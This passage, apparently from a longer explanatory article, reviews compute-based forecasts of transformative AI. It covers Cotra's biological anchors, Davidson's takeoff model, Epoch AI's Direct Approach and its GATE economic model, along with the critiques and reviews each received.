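- **Algorithmic progress:** how quickly better methods lower that requirement
- **Price of compute:** the number of FLOP a dollar buys
- **Spending:** the most a developer would pay for one training run

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the size of the largest affordable training run in any year. Transformative AI becomes feasible when that run is as large as the amount of compute needed to train it, which falls each year as methods improve.

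Cotra estimated the requirement from six "anchors", biological quantities that might indicate how much computation it takes to produce human-level intelligence. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a person of about thirty has lived for 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is the computation performed by all animal brains over evolution. Another starts from the size of the human genome.

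The other three anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. They differ in how long the model must act before its performance can be judged, from seconds to years. Longer tasks require more computation per example, which increases the total needed for training.

According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90 percent of the probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are far too low. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that the result covers more than 20 orders of magnitude and that the method makes no checkable intermediate predictions. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts lists the model's median date as 2052.

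In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She did so mainly because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, not because of new measurements. AI that automates most machine learning research now seemed enough, since it could quickly produce AI that automates the rest of science. That also made the anchors that required less compute, with tasks of seconds or minutes, more plausible. She also found that she had underestimated the FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Cotra wrote that a large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgment, which gave her a reason to update too slowly.

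### Which inputs held up

By 2026 there was enough data to check the report's growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them with Epoch's measurements, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. The table's older value for physical compute follows from the other two.

| Input | Cotra's 2020 report | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
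| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times a year | 3.0 times a year |
| Physical compute in the largest runs | about 2.8 times a year | 3.6 times a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
| FLOP per dollar in 2023 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ (projected) | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The last row takes Cotra's original estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and projects it forward, doubling every two and a half years. Epoch's figure, which its 2023 forecasting model assumes, is less than twice as high. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate tenfold, and a projection from that corrected estimate would have been higher than Epoch's figure.

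The large error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she had written that she spent less time on than any other main input. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image-recognition models, but assumed slower progress than they had found, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at transformative AI.

Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take almost 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, and less than 12 at 10.7 times a year. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress cuts the 22 years to 13. Cotra's median was later than any of these figures imply because her model doesn't let spending grow at the early rate forever. Epoch's later estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.7 to 6 times a year, so the corrected value is also unsettled.

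Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders, had anticipated the problem, arguing that the report was overconfident because it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of compute, when both were uncertain. A sensitivity analysis using ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on the input Cotra had studied least. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

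None of Epoch's measurements replaced Cotra's estimate of how much compute transformative AI would require. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that this estimate was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The retrospective is more generous. It argues that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The lowest anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP, has been ruled out, since GPT-4 used about twenty times that much compute and did not transform the economy. The other anchors can't be tested yet.

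### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra treated spending growth and improvements in methods as trends that continue on their own. Tom Davidson, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, included AI's effects on both in his 2023 model, which estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them.

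Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he explains that the model interpolates between the two, so each increase in compute automates more tasks. Some of those tasks are research on chips and algorithms. Automating them speeds up the growth of effective compute, which automates further tasks.

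At a constant growth rate of 3.6 times a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about seven years. With the feedback, the median is three years, according to the abstract Coefficient Giving has online. Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, about a decade earlier than Cotra's.

Epoch built the software for this framework but did not devise it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks Sevilla, Eduardo Infante-Roldán and others at Epoch for coding the full model, creating the interactive version and making many suggestions. Epoch AI's staff page *Edu Roldán* dates the public website to January 2023. The website let anyone change an input and see how the forecast date changed, without asking Davidson or reading the whole report. The compute requirement still came mostly from Cotra's anchors.

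Crox later put Epoch's growth rates into the model and got a date of about 2030. Better data explains only part of this change, though the retrospective presents it as the cause. The new rates moved full automation from 2040, the date in the version he used, to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from a judgment that models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's framework, that lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. There was little evidence for the 2.5 percent figure, and Crox considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible.

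### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu wanted to derive the compute requirement from data on language models instead of brains. Their idea, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, is that a model able to write scientific papers that an expert cannot tell from real ones can probably do much of what scientists do. A scaling law predicts how closely the text of a model trained with a given amount of compute will resemble human text, so it can be used to estimate how much compute a model would need to write such papers.

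The method starts from the reducible loss, the part of a language model's error that more parameters (N) and data (D) can remove. In the formula error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, the reducible loss is A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ. Researchers measure it in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. If E is the unpredictability of human writing, the reducible loss is also the average evidence each token of human text gives that a person, not the model, wrote the text.

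Suppose that an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the model and a human are to write any given word, starts with even odds. Each token shifts the logarithm of the odds, on average by the size of the reducible loss. For a model with a gap of 0.01 nats per token, the judge reaches odds of 10 to 1 after about

ln 10 ÷ 0.01 = 2.3 ÷ 0.01 = 230 tokens

or roughly 170 words. If the gap were 0.001 nats, the judge would need 2,300 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu use a slightly more exact version, from the theory of tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which also allows for the judge reaching the wrong verdict.

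People are worse at this than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert learns from each token more slowly by a constant factor, the "slowdown". With a slowdown of 50, the expert needs about 11,500 tokens to reach the verdict that took the ideal judge 230. The gap a model has to reach is then

reducible loss = slowdown × ln(odds) ÷ required length

The required length is the amount of text over which the model must pass for human. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch polled its staff and arrived at a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. The slowdown estimate also came from a poll, with a median of 53.

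With those middle values and odds of 10 to 1, the reducible loss has to fall to 53 × 2.3 ÷ 21,000, or 0.0058 nats per token. The last step uses the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, where the exponents a and b are 0.34 and 0.28. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power

-(a × b) ÷ (a + b) = -0.154

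With Epoch's values for the other constants and the algorithms of 2023, reaching a loss of 0.0058 takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu call this an upper bound because developers may find a way to automate science that takes less compute than imitating scientists' writing word by word.

### From compute to a date

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, published in May 2023, estimates an arrival date from the compute requirement. It begins by giving less probability to requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because training runs of about that size had not produced transformative AI. Because the requirement is an upper bound rather than a best guess, the model then lowers the whole distribution, reducing each value's distance from 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale to five-sevenths of what it was. A requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP becomes about 3 × 10³¹.

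On the supply side, the model assumes that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Spending, hardware and algorithms then improve at rates drawn from past trends, up to limits. For example, the cost of a training run is capped at a share of world output that ranges from 0.014 to 1.5 percent. The program repeats the calculation many times with different random draws and counts how often effective compute exceeds the requirement by each year.

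The remaining gap in this example is about a millionfold. If effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as in the older forecasts, the gap would close around 2034. At a factor of 10.7 a year, it would close around 2029. Without the five-sevenths adjustment, the dates would be about 2038 and 2031.

In 2024, Henshall reported the model's estimate as a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2033, which is the figure most people quote. Epoch AI's page now gives a median of 2029, with a 57 percent chance by 2030 and an 85 percent chance by 2050. The estimates probably differ because Epoch raised its default growth rates for investment and algorithmic progress in October 2023. The ninetieth percentile is 2084, and there is a 9 percent chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never. In the slowest simulations, spending and algorithms reach their limits before the requirement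 is met.

### Testing the argument

Text that reads like a scientist's work doesn't always show that the writer can do the work, because a paper about an experiment nobody ran can look exactly like a paper about a real one. Barnett and Besiroglu's argument is stronger when the text contains the whole task, as with a mathematical proof or a computer program that can be checked by running it. They also allow for a judge with tools and unlimited time, who could try to repeat the experiment.

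But such a judge would be much harder to fool. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The requirement would rise from 10³⁴ FLOP for a human judge who is 53 times slower than the ideal to about 10⁴⁵ FLOP for the ideal judge. The claim that passing for human implies competence requires a strong judge, but the 10³⁴ FLOP estimate assumes a weak one. A real expert with a laboratory would be somewhere in between, and the method can't determine where without an experiment.

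Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, which is how many times more text a person needs than an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a human's. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure who or what wrote it, with rewards for speed and accuracy. The middle 70 percent of the polled distribution for the slowdown runs from about 10 to 290, which changes the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. The range for the required text length changes it by another thirteen. Barnett and Besiroglu hoped that experiments could remove several orders of magnitude of uncertainty, but the interactive model still uses the poll results.

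The scaling law is a further weakness. DeepMind fitted it to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on internet text, and 10³⁴ FLOP is more than ten orders of magnitude above the compute used to train the largest of them. The method also depends on the small difference between a model's total error and E, which nobody can observe directly. Epoch's simulations give each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. With the other constants fixed, raising both exponents by that much lowers the requirement in the example to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch considers feasible by 2030, while lowering both by the same amount raises the requirement to 3 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

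The date is less sensitive to the compute requirement than these numbers suggest, because growth of 10.7 times a year covers a factor of 90 in only about two years. Any fast exponential trend has this effect, which also explains how Cotra's very different method could give similar dates with the new growth rates. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either method's estimate of the requirement is correct.

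### What the forecasters themselves expected

Epoch AI warned readers not to take the interactive model's output as its authors' overall view. In June 2024, Sevilla told Henshall that team members' predictions for transformative AI ranged from a decade to a century away, so the model's date of 2033 was earlier than even the team's earliest forecast. (*Time* first printed the shortest prediction as one year and corrected it the next day.) Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which sets out one researcher's view, gives a 47 percent chance of transformative AI before 2043.

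Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends, gave a more detailed forecast in an episode of its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, published on September 4, 2025. They extended current trends to 2040. Their most likely years for AI that can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person were 2034 and 2035. One of them gave a 90 percent interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. The other called the method very crude and put the median perhaps a decade after the most likely year, reasoning that there were more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

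In the conversation, Epoch AI's researchers expected the largest training run to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a thousand times the size of the largest runs in 2025. They compared that increase with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, asked what a model that much better could do, and allowed a few more years for the tasks that are hardest to automate. One researcher also expected growth in training compute to fall below fivefold within about two years, because companies don't want to wait more than a few months for a run to finish. No run since Grok 4 is known to have set a new record, which fits that prediction, but companies may not have disclosed larger runs.

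One of the two expected that by 2030 AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with guidance from people. One of them would "not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, within five years.

Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) gave a median probability of 60 percent that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis. In late 2025, a small group of forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the date for a solution to it, by anyone, at December 2059. Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude on November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

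Sevilla and Edelman were closer than either group, but they still expected slower progress than occurred. Their remark was not a probability, so it is hard to score. Success in mathematics also does not show that their dates for all cognitive tasks are too late. In the same month as the proof, Epoch found that no model met the standard it sets for its employees on any task from its own work.

Ege Erdil, who worked on several of Epoch's models before leaving, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil has been too cautious before. In an earlier discussion with Cotra and others, he described a world in which a single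 AI company might earn about $30 billion a year after ten years. OpenAI earned $4 billion in 2024, and AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year, a pace that would take OpenAI past $30 billion in 2026.

### Why build a model without adopting its answer

The forecast date depends heavily on the kind of model used. In Epoch AI's comparison, the medians of five formal models ranged from 2052 to after 3000, while four forecasts based on judgment, including Cotra's revision, had medians between 2039 and 2059. Staff gave the biological anchors half the total weight across the models, but the weighted average still had a median of 2089. That now looks much too late, and a forecaster would have done better to trust informed judgment over the models.

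The Direct Approach also depends on judgment. Besides the required length and the slowdown, three other inputs came from internal polls: how far algorithmic progress in image recognition carries over to transformative AI, how far algorithms can improve in total, and how much chips can gain from specialization. Much of the model's output therefore reflects the staff's own opinions. When researchers put their overall forecast ten years later than the model's, they either doubt some of their own inputs or expect obstacles that the model leaves out, such as regulation or a loss of investors' confidence. The gap would be more useful if Epoch had said which of these explains it.

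A formal model lets other people find and correct a specific mistake. Cotra's date was wrong by perhaps twenty years, but critics could trace most of the error to one growth rate, replace it and get a new date. Nobody can do that with a bare statement that transformative AI is thirty years away. A formal model also shows which measurements are worth making. The Direct Approach implied that the experiment on human judges would be more useful than another count of chips.

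This only works while someone keeps the model up to date. Epoch disabled the interactive controls in March 2024, when it changed its website, but left the code available for anyone to run. Since then, the largest known training run has grown to about fifty times the 10²⁵ FLOP that the model uses as evidence, and Epoch has published a higher estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Updating the training run figure would push the date later and updating the rate of progress would bring it forward, but the median on the page is still 2029.

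## Modelling AI and the economy together

Cotra's report and Epoch's Direct Approach took growth in spending on training runs as given. But investors will pay more for training if AI can do more valuable work, and that work makes the world richer and able to afford more chips. Davidson's takeoff model included this feedback loop, but its users had to choose how fast spending would grow.

Climate economists deal with a similar loop. Economic activity emits carbon, carbon warms the planet, and warming damages the economy. The economist William Nordhaus combined both halves of this loop in one set of equations, the DICE model. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the field, calls DICE the most popular model of its kind. Sevilla has compared Epoch's approach to Nordhaus's. Henshall opened the *Time* profile of Sevilla with a similar comparison, asking readers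 to imagine climate policy based on the vague predictions of pundits and chief executives.

The comparison with climate models has limits. Climate modellers can check the physical part of their models against a long temperature record, but no such record exists of AI automating an economy. The feedback also differs, because warming slows the economy that causes it while automation funds more automation, so a small error in a model of AI's economic effects can grow quickly.

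Epoch released its integrated assessment model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), in March 2025, with a website where anyone can change the inputs. The paper, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), lists six main authors and three people who built the software and website. Ege Erdil wrote the prototype, and Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economics.

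### From investment to effective compute

The first part of GATE converts money into effective compute:

cost of one effective FLOP per year = 1 ÷ (H × S)

H is hardware efficiency, the number of FLOP per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. It starts at 10¹⁸, based on Nvidia's H100. S is software efficiency, the number of effective FLOP per physical FLOP, and it starts at 1.

Research spending improves both. For software,

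growth rate of S = θ × S^(-φ) × (research spending)^λ

and hardware follows the same formula with its own constants. The authors set θ so that the formula matches their estimates of current growth, 70 percent a year for software and 27.5 percent for hardware. The exponent λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent. The other exponent, φ, makes further progress harder as the easy ideas run out. With its default value for software, 0.32, research spending has to rise almost fivefold each time efficiency doubles just to keep progress at the same pace. For hardware, an increase of about 46 percent is enough. Progress also slows as either kind of efficiency approaches a ceiling.

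A better chip helps only those who buy it, while a better algorithm can run on every chip already installed. GATE keeps the two apart in its equation for the stock of effective compute, C:

yearly change in C = (growth rate of S) × C - 0.3 × C + (new investment) × H × S

The middle term removes 30 percent of the stock each year for wear and obsolescence. An example shows how the other two terms differ. If an owner with a million chips buys 500,000 new ones that are twice as fast, the owner's computing power doubles, ignoring wear, to the equivalent of 2 million old chips. If algorithms also become twice as efficient, it doubles again, to the equivalent of 4 million. An owner who bought no new chips would not benefit from their speed but would still get the full benefit of the better algorithms.

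Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra, because chip factories take about two years to build. At the default settings, expanding the stock by half within a year costs 3.75 times the normal price of the chips, and doubling it costs ten times. GATE also caps total computation at the level where its heat would start to affect the planet, but the cap is far too high to matter early on.

### From compute to automated tasks

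GATE divides effective compute between training and inference. Developers pay for training once and can then copy the model freely, but they pay for inference every time someone uses it. Up to a point, inference can replace training, because a model that works on a problem for longer can solve harder problems:

capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

With m at its default of 2, using 100 times as much inference compute has the same effect as using 10 times as much training compute. Inference compute can be multiplied by at most 100,000, which has the same effect as using about 300 times as much training compute.

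The model then ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest for AI, and treats the easiest tenth as already automated. Above a certain threshold, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of capability, until it reaches 100 percent at 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP. An input called the FLOP gap sets the threshold. By default, the threshold is 5.9 orders of magnitude below full automation, which is 55 percent of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and full automation. From that point, each tenfold increase in capability automates another 15 percent of all tasks.

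The line begins at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but extra inference can supply a factor of 300, so a training run of about 10²⁸ effective FLOP is enough. GATE assumes that at the start of 2025 the world could already devote about that much computation a year to running AI, which helps explain why automation takes off so early in the default results.

Inference compute also determines how many "digital workers" AI supplies for each automated task:

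digital workers = inference compute for the task ÷ compute that one worker needs

The compute needed ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task, which the authors base on software that reads printed characters, to 10²⁴ for the hardest, which they base on the human brain. At GATE's starting price for chips, a digital worker for a task in the middle of the range needs about $32 of hardware, and one for the hardest task needs $1 million. These figures apply once the largest model has had enough training for the task. A smaller model needs far more inference compute to do the same work.

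### How human tasks limit growth

People and digital workers together perform the economy's tasks, which GATE combines into a single quantity of labor:

labor = (average over all tasks of (work done on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

output = constant × labor^0.65 × capital^0.35

The substitution parameter ρ is -0.65 by default. A negative value means a lot of work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. A hospital that could read a million scans an hour would still need someone to operate on the patients. Economists call the resulting drag on growth a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied how sectors with slow productivity growth come to dominate an economy's costs.

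The loop is easier to follow in a simplified version. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of tasks and does n times as much work on them as people did before, while people on other tasks stay where they are and ordinary capital does not change. With the default values, the exponents cancel and

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 - f + f × n^(-0.65))

World output starts at $110 trillion in GATE. If AI takes over a third of all tasks, the formula gives:

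| Work done on the automated tasks | World output |
|---|---|
| Same as before | $110 trillion |
| 10 times as much | $148 trillion |
| 100 times as much | $161 trillion |
| 1,000 times as much | $164 trillion |
| Unlimited | $165 trillion |

Suppose the world spends a fifth of its output on AI. When AI does ten times as much work on the tasks it already does, output rises to $148 trillion and the AI budget grows from $22 trillion to $30 trillion. The world could use the new money to run ten times as many digital workers on the same tasks, which would raise output by 8 percent, to $161 trillion. Or it could train a model with ten times the capability, automate another 15 percent of tasks, and raise output by 19 percent, to $176 trillion. The AI budget would then be $35 trillion, which helps pay for the next round. The bigger budget covers only a small part of a tenfold increase in compute.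 Most of the increase has to come from better chips and algorithms, which at the starting rates make each dollar of new hardware about 2.2 times as productive every year.

While people still do two-thirds of tasks, output in this example cannot pass $165 trillion, however cheap digital workers become. If AI did nine-tenths of tasks, the limit would be $1,100 trillion, and it disappears only when AI does every task. By default, people in GATE whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining ones, which would raise the limit in the example from $165 trillion to about $215 trillion. Users can instead assume that those people never find other work.

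### A planner who knows what is coming

GATE has no companies, banks or markets. Instead, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware and research on chips and algorithms, and divides compute between training and inference. The planner wants to maximize the total satisfaction people get from consumption over time, where

satisfaction = (c^(1-η) - 1) ÷ (1 - η)

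and c is consumption per person. With η at 1.45, an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The planner also discounts the future by 5 percent a year. To find the best plan, the software starts with a guess for every year's choices over about 160 years and adjusts them repeatedly to raise the total, the same basic method that developers use to train neural networks.

In the default version, the planner knows from the start that full automation is possible and how much compute it requires. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth an enormous sum.

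The planner therefore spends heavily from the first year. Under the default settings in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that announced the model, it puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Actual spending on AI hardware in 2024 was about $200 billion, by GATE's estimate. During automation, the economy grows by roughly 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3 percent. Even with conservative assumptions about research, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In the default run, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027.

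Epoch AI called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic and recommended treating the results as a qualitative description of dynamics that AI is likely to produce, rather than as precise quantitative predictions. In the documentation, Epoch AI adds that the results are not its own forecasts and that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan. It advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

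The warning was fair, but growth of 6 percent a year and growth of 60 percent would produce very different worlds, so the difference matters even to someone who wants only the qualitative picture.

### Which inputs come from data

GATE's inputs for the ordinary economy come from data. Most of the inputs that determine the speed of automation do not.

| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World output and workforce | $110 trillion and 3.6 billion people | World Bank statistics |
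| Yearly loss of AI chips | 30 percent | Failures among 18,688 chips in one supercomputer |
| Returns to research spending (λ) | 0.14 | Progress in the chess program Stockfish, with an adjustment |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | -0.65 | Studies of how easily machines replace workers |
| Compute for full automation | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP | Cotra's biological anchors |
| FLOP gap | 55 percent | The authors' judgment |

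The evidence for GATE's substitution parameter is weaker than it looks, because the studies behind it measured how easily capital can replace labor across the US economy, while the parameter describes how easily one task can replace another. Erdil and colleagues chose a value near the middle of the published range. In the simplified example, with unlimited digital workers on a third of tasks, output would rise by 24 percent at one end of that range and almost sixfold at the other.

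The authors acknowledge that their evidence for the FLOP gap is weak. They call their ceiling on software efficiency highly speculative, and the paper gives it as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. They based their estimate that one-tenth of tasks are already automated on the share of world output spent on computing and a study of how work changed between 1987 and 2017, but it is a rough estimate of something nobody measures directly.

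GATE bases its most important input, the compute needed for full automation, on Cotra's 2020 report rather than on Epoch's own estimate from the Direct Approach.

GATE is hard to test as a whole against past data because its simulation starts in 2025. It also gives no figures for wages, prices or interest rates, though the authors concede that these would make it easier to check. GATE is therefore a fairly standard economic model attached to a mostly conjectural model of automation.

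### Two reviews, from economics and from AI

Epoch published full reviews by Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research. They objected to different parts of the model.

In his review, which Epoch AI hosts online, Golub wrote that to his knowledge nobody had previously included the difference between hardware and software gains in a macroeconomic model, and that doing so was critical. The difference affects investment because a buyer may want to wait for better chips but has no reason to wait for algorithms that will run on the old ones. He also liked the model's serious treatment of physical limits and bottlenecks, which many discussions among technology leaders lack. He recommended publication and thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal.

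His one real disagreement was with the idea that AI turns labor into something an economy can accumulate. He argued that companies accumulate algorithms and specialized machines, while a digital worker is a running copy of a model that they switch on and off as needed. A footnote in the paper agrees with much of this, describing labor accumulation as a metaphor for a process that resembles ordinary capital accumulation. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the paper's equations already track chips and algorithms.

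Golub's objection to the fixed ρ matters more for the results. AI might first do routine tasks that make experienced staff more productive, and later supervise or replace them. A single constant can't represent that change. The published paper acknowledges this and cites the research Golub recommended, but keeps ρ constant. Epoch's response was reasonable, because Golub had advised against modelling the change in this version, but it remains unclear whether the main results would hold if ρ varied.

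He also wanted GATE to include taxes, subsidies and other policies that push investment away from the planner's choice. The model has an optional setting that reduces research investment, on the theory that companies capture only part of the benefits of their discoveries. Golub pointed out that AI companies also ignore some of the harm they might cause, such as making dangerous weapons easier to obtain, so it isn't obvious that they invest too little. Potlogea and Ho later briefly acknowledged this point.

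Another criticism concerned the tradeoff between training and inference. Golub noted that the largest models usually cost the most to use, whereas GATE treats a larger model as cheaper to run on a hard task. Both can be true if the larger model solves the problem with much less text, but he wanted the authors to state this mechanism. They seem to have reworded the passage he quoted, and the published version explains that a smaller model has to rely heavily on inference. It does not include the calculation of cost per token that he had asked for.

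He also asked for the main text to explain briefly how the software finds the planner's best choices. That explanation is still in an appendix, which contains unfinished drafting notes. These include a suggestion to describe how the software avoids getting stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he said GATE describes better than earlier models how AI earns money and how that money pays for new chip factories. But he thought it made "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions, in effect ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. In GATE, AI can at most do everything a person can. Once it can, further training has no value and the compute used for it falls to zero. AI also cannot redesign the chip industry to expand much faster.

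He pointed out that GATE allocates no compute to AI researchers' experiments, though he believed developers were using more compute for research than for either training or useful inference. Epoch's account of how OpenAI developed GPT-5 supports the general point that experiments use a lot of compute. If they do, growth in compute speeds up research directly, but in GATE it can do so only by raising output, which then raises research budgets.

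Greenblatt ran the website's most aggressive preset, which uses ninety-fifth-percentile inputs, and AI still progressed more slowly than in his own median forecast. He suspected that no inputs would reproduce his views. With one set of inputs, the simulation never finished. He also struggled to see what GATE added to Davidson's model and asked for concrete results in the paper.

Potlogea and Ho supplied some of those results three months later. They also confirmed that GATE can't produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms while the wider economy changes little. The closest scenario it can produce requires the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000 percent a year. This answers Greenblatt's question about what the model covers, but it doesn't resolve his objection.

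### Twenty-three percent in 2027

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast on the Empiricrafting newsletter, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) focused on the 23 percent figure. Both are economists, Seth Benzell at Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin at Boston University. Benzell joked that the easiest way to get such growth in 2027 would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026. Before discussing the paper, they put the chance of it at about one in a thousand, and they had hardly changed their minds afterwards.

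For the economy to grow 23 percent in a year, output has to rise by an average of 23 percent across all sectors, including mining, cleaning and housing. Benzell assumed that people could do about a quarter of all work remotely, without any new machinery. On that assumption, AI would have to take over all of that work at once to have a chance of producing so much growth, because two years is too short to build robots for the rest. Fradkin added that companies usually spend years reorganizing around a new technology before the gains appear in economic statistics.

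They also questioned whether one number can describe how well any task substitutes for any other. Nobody knows how to estimate that number for trimming a hedge and driving a bus, and GATE requires it to be the same for every pair of tasks. Benzell thought that the tasks in most pairs might substitute for each other fairly well, but that the few pairs that don't would hold back the economy. He therefore advised users to choose a more negative ρ.

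Benzell's strongest objection was to the planner, which affects the results mainly by setting how much the world saves. He thought users should choose that amount directly, and had told Besiroglu so a year earlier. A single planner acting for everyone can't represent how governments influence saving through their deficits, or how full automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. GATE also leaves out the fact that several companies train similar models at the same time, which wastes some of the investment.

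Fradkin and Benzell thought GATE's link between compute and automation was essentially made up. When Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap from 55 to 40 percent, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic inputs the website allowed, Benzell still got 10 percent growth around 2030. A user who doubts that AI will soon transform the economy can't express that view in GATE, and Greenblatt, who expected larger effects, couldn't express his either. Both complaints can be right, because GATE converts early automation into output very quickly but leaves out what AI might do once it surpasses people.

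Benzell and Fradkin did like GATE's distinction between training and inference, which Benzell had not seen other economists treat carefully, and the way it measures the supply of digital workers. They also noted that the model is too cautious in one respect, because its AI never invents anything except better chips and algorithms. Fradkin concluded that GATE gave economists and technologists a clearer way to discuss their disagreements, even if neither host would use it to make predictions.

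### The follow-up

Potlogea and Ho agreed in June 2025 that 23 percent growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. They were more interested in how little automation it took to produce fast growth in GATE. With default inputs, growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of tasks. It passed 30 percent, their definition of explosive growth, when AI could do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

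They then turned on three optional settings that slow growth in the model. The first cuts the apparent return on research to a tenth. The second makes the planner give even odds to automation stopping at 30 percent of tasks or continuing to 100 percent, until experience shows which is correct. The third prevents people from moving to new tasks. With all three on, when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, growth was still 12 percent a year, about the peak rate of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. It became explosive near full automation.

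This shows that the result doesn't depend on any one of the three settings. It is weaker evidence about the real economy, because every version keeps the assumption that enough compute will eventually automate everything. Once that happens, the bottlenecks disappear and the economy can expand its workforce by building chips.

GATE's estimate of the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project planned to spend on infrastructure. Reducing the return on research barely changed this. Adding the planner's uncertainty lowered the initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap. They suggested that future regulation, the unknown cost of robots and investors' caution might contribute, and acknowledged that investors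 might see something missing from GATE.

They nevertheless counted the gap as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI. That is hard to accept, because the amount of investment is one of the main things GATE is supposed to explain, and its figure for the first year was far off. The authors' broader conclusion, that confidence in either explosive growth or its impossibility is unjustified, is easier to defend. They supported it partly by noting that GATE had critics on both sides, but both sets of critics may be right about different parts of the model.

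### What has become of GATE
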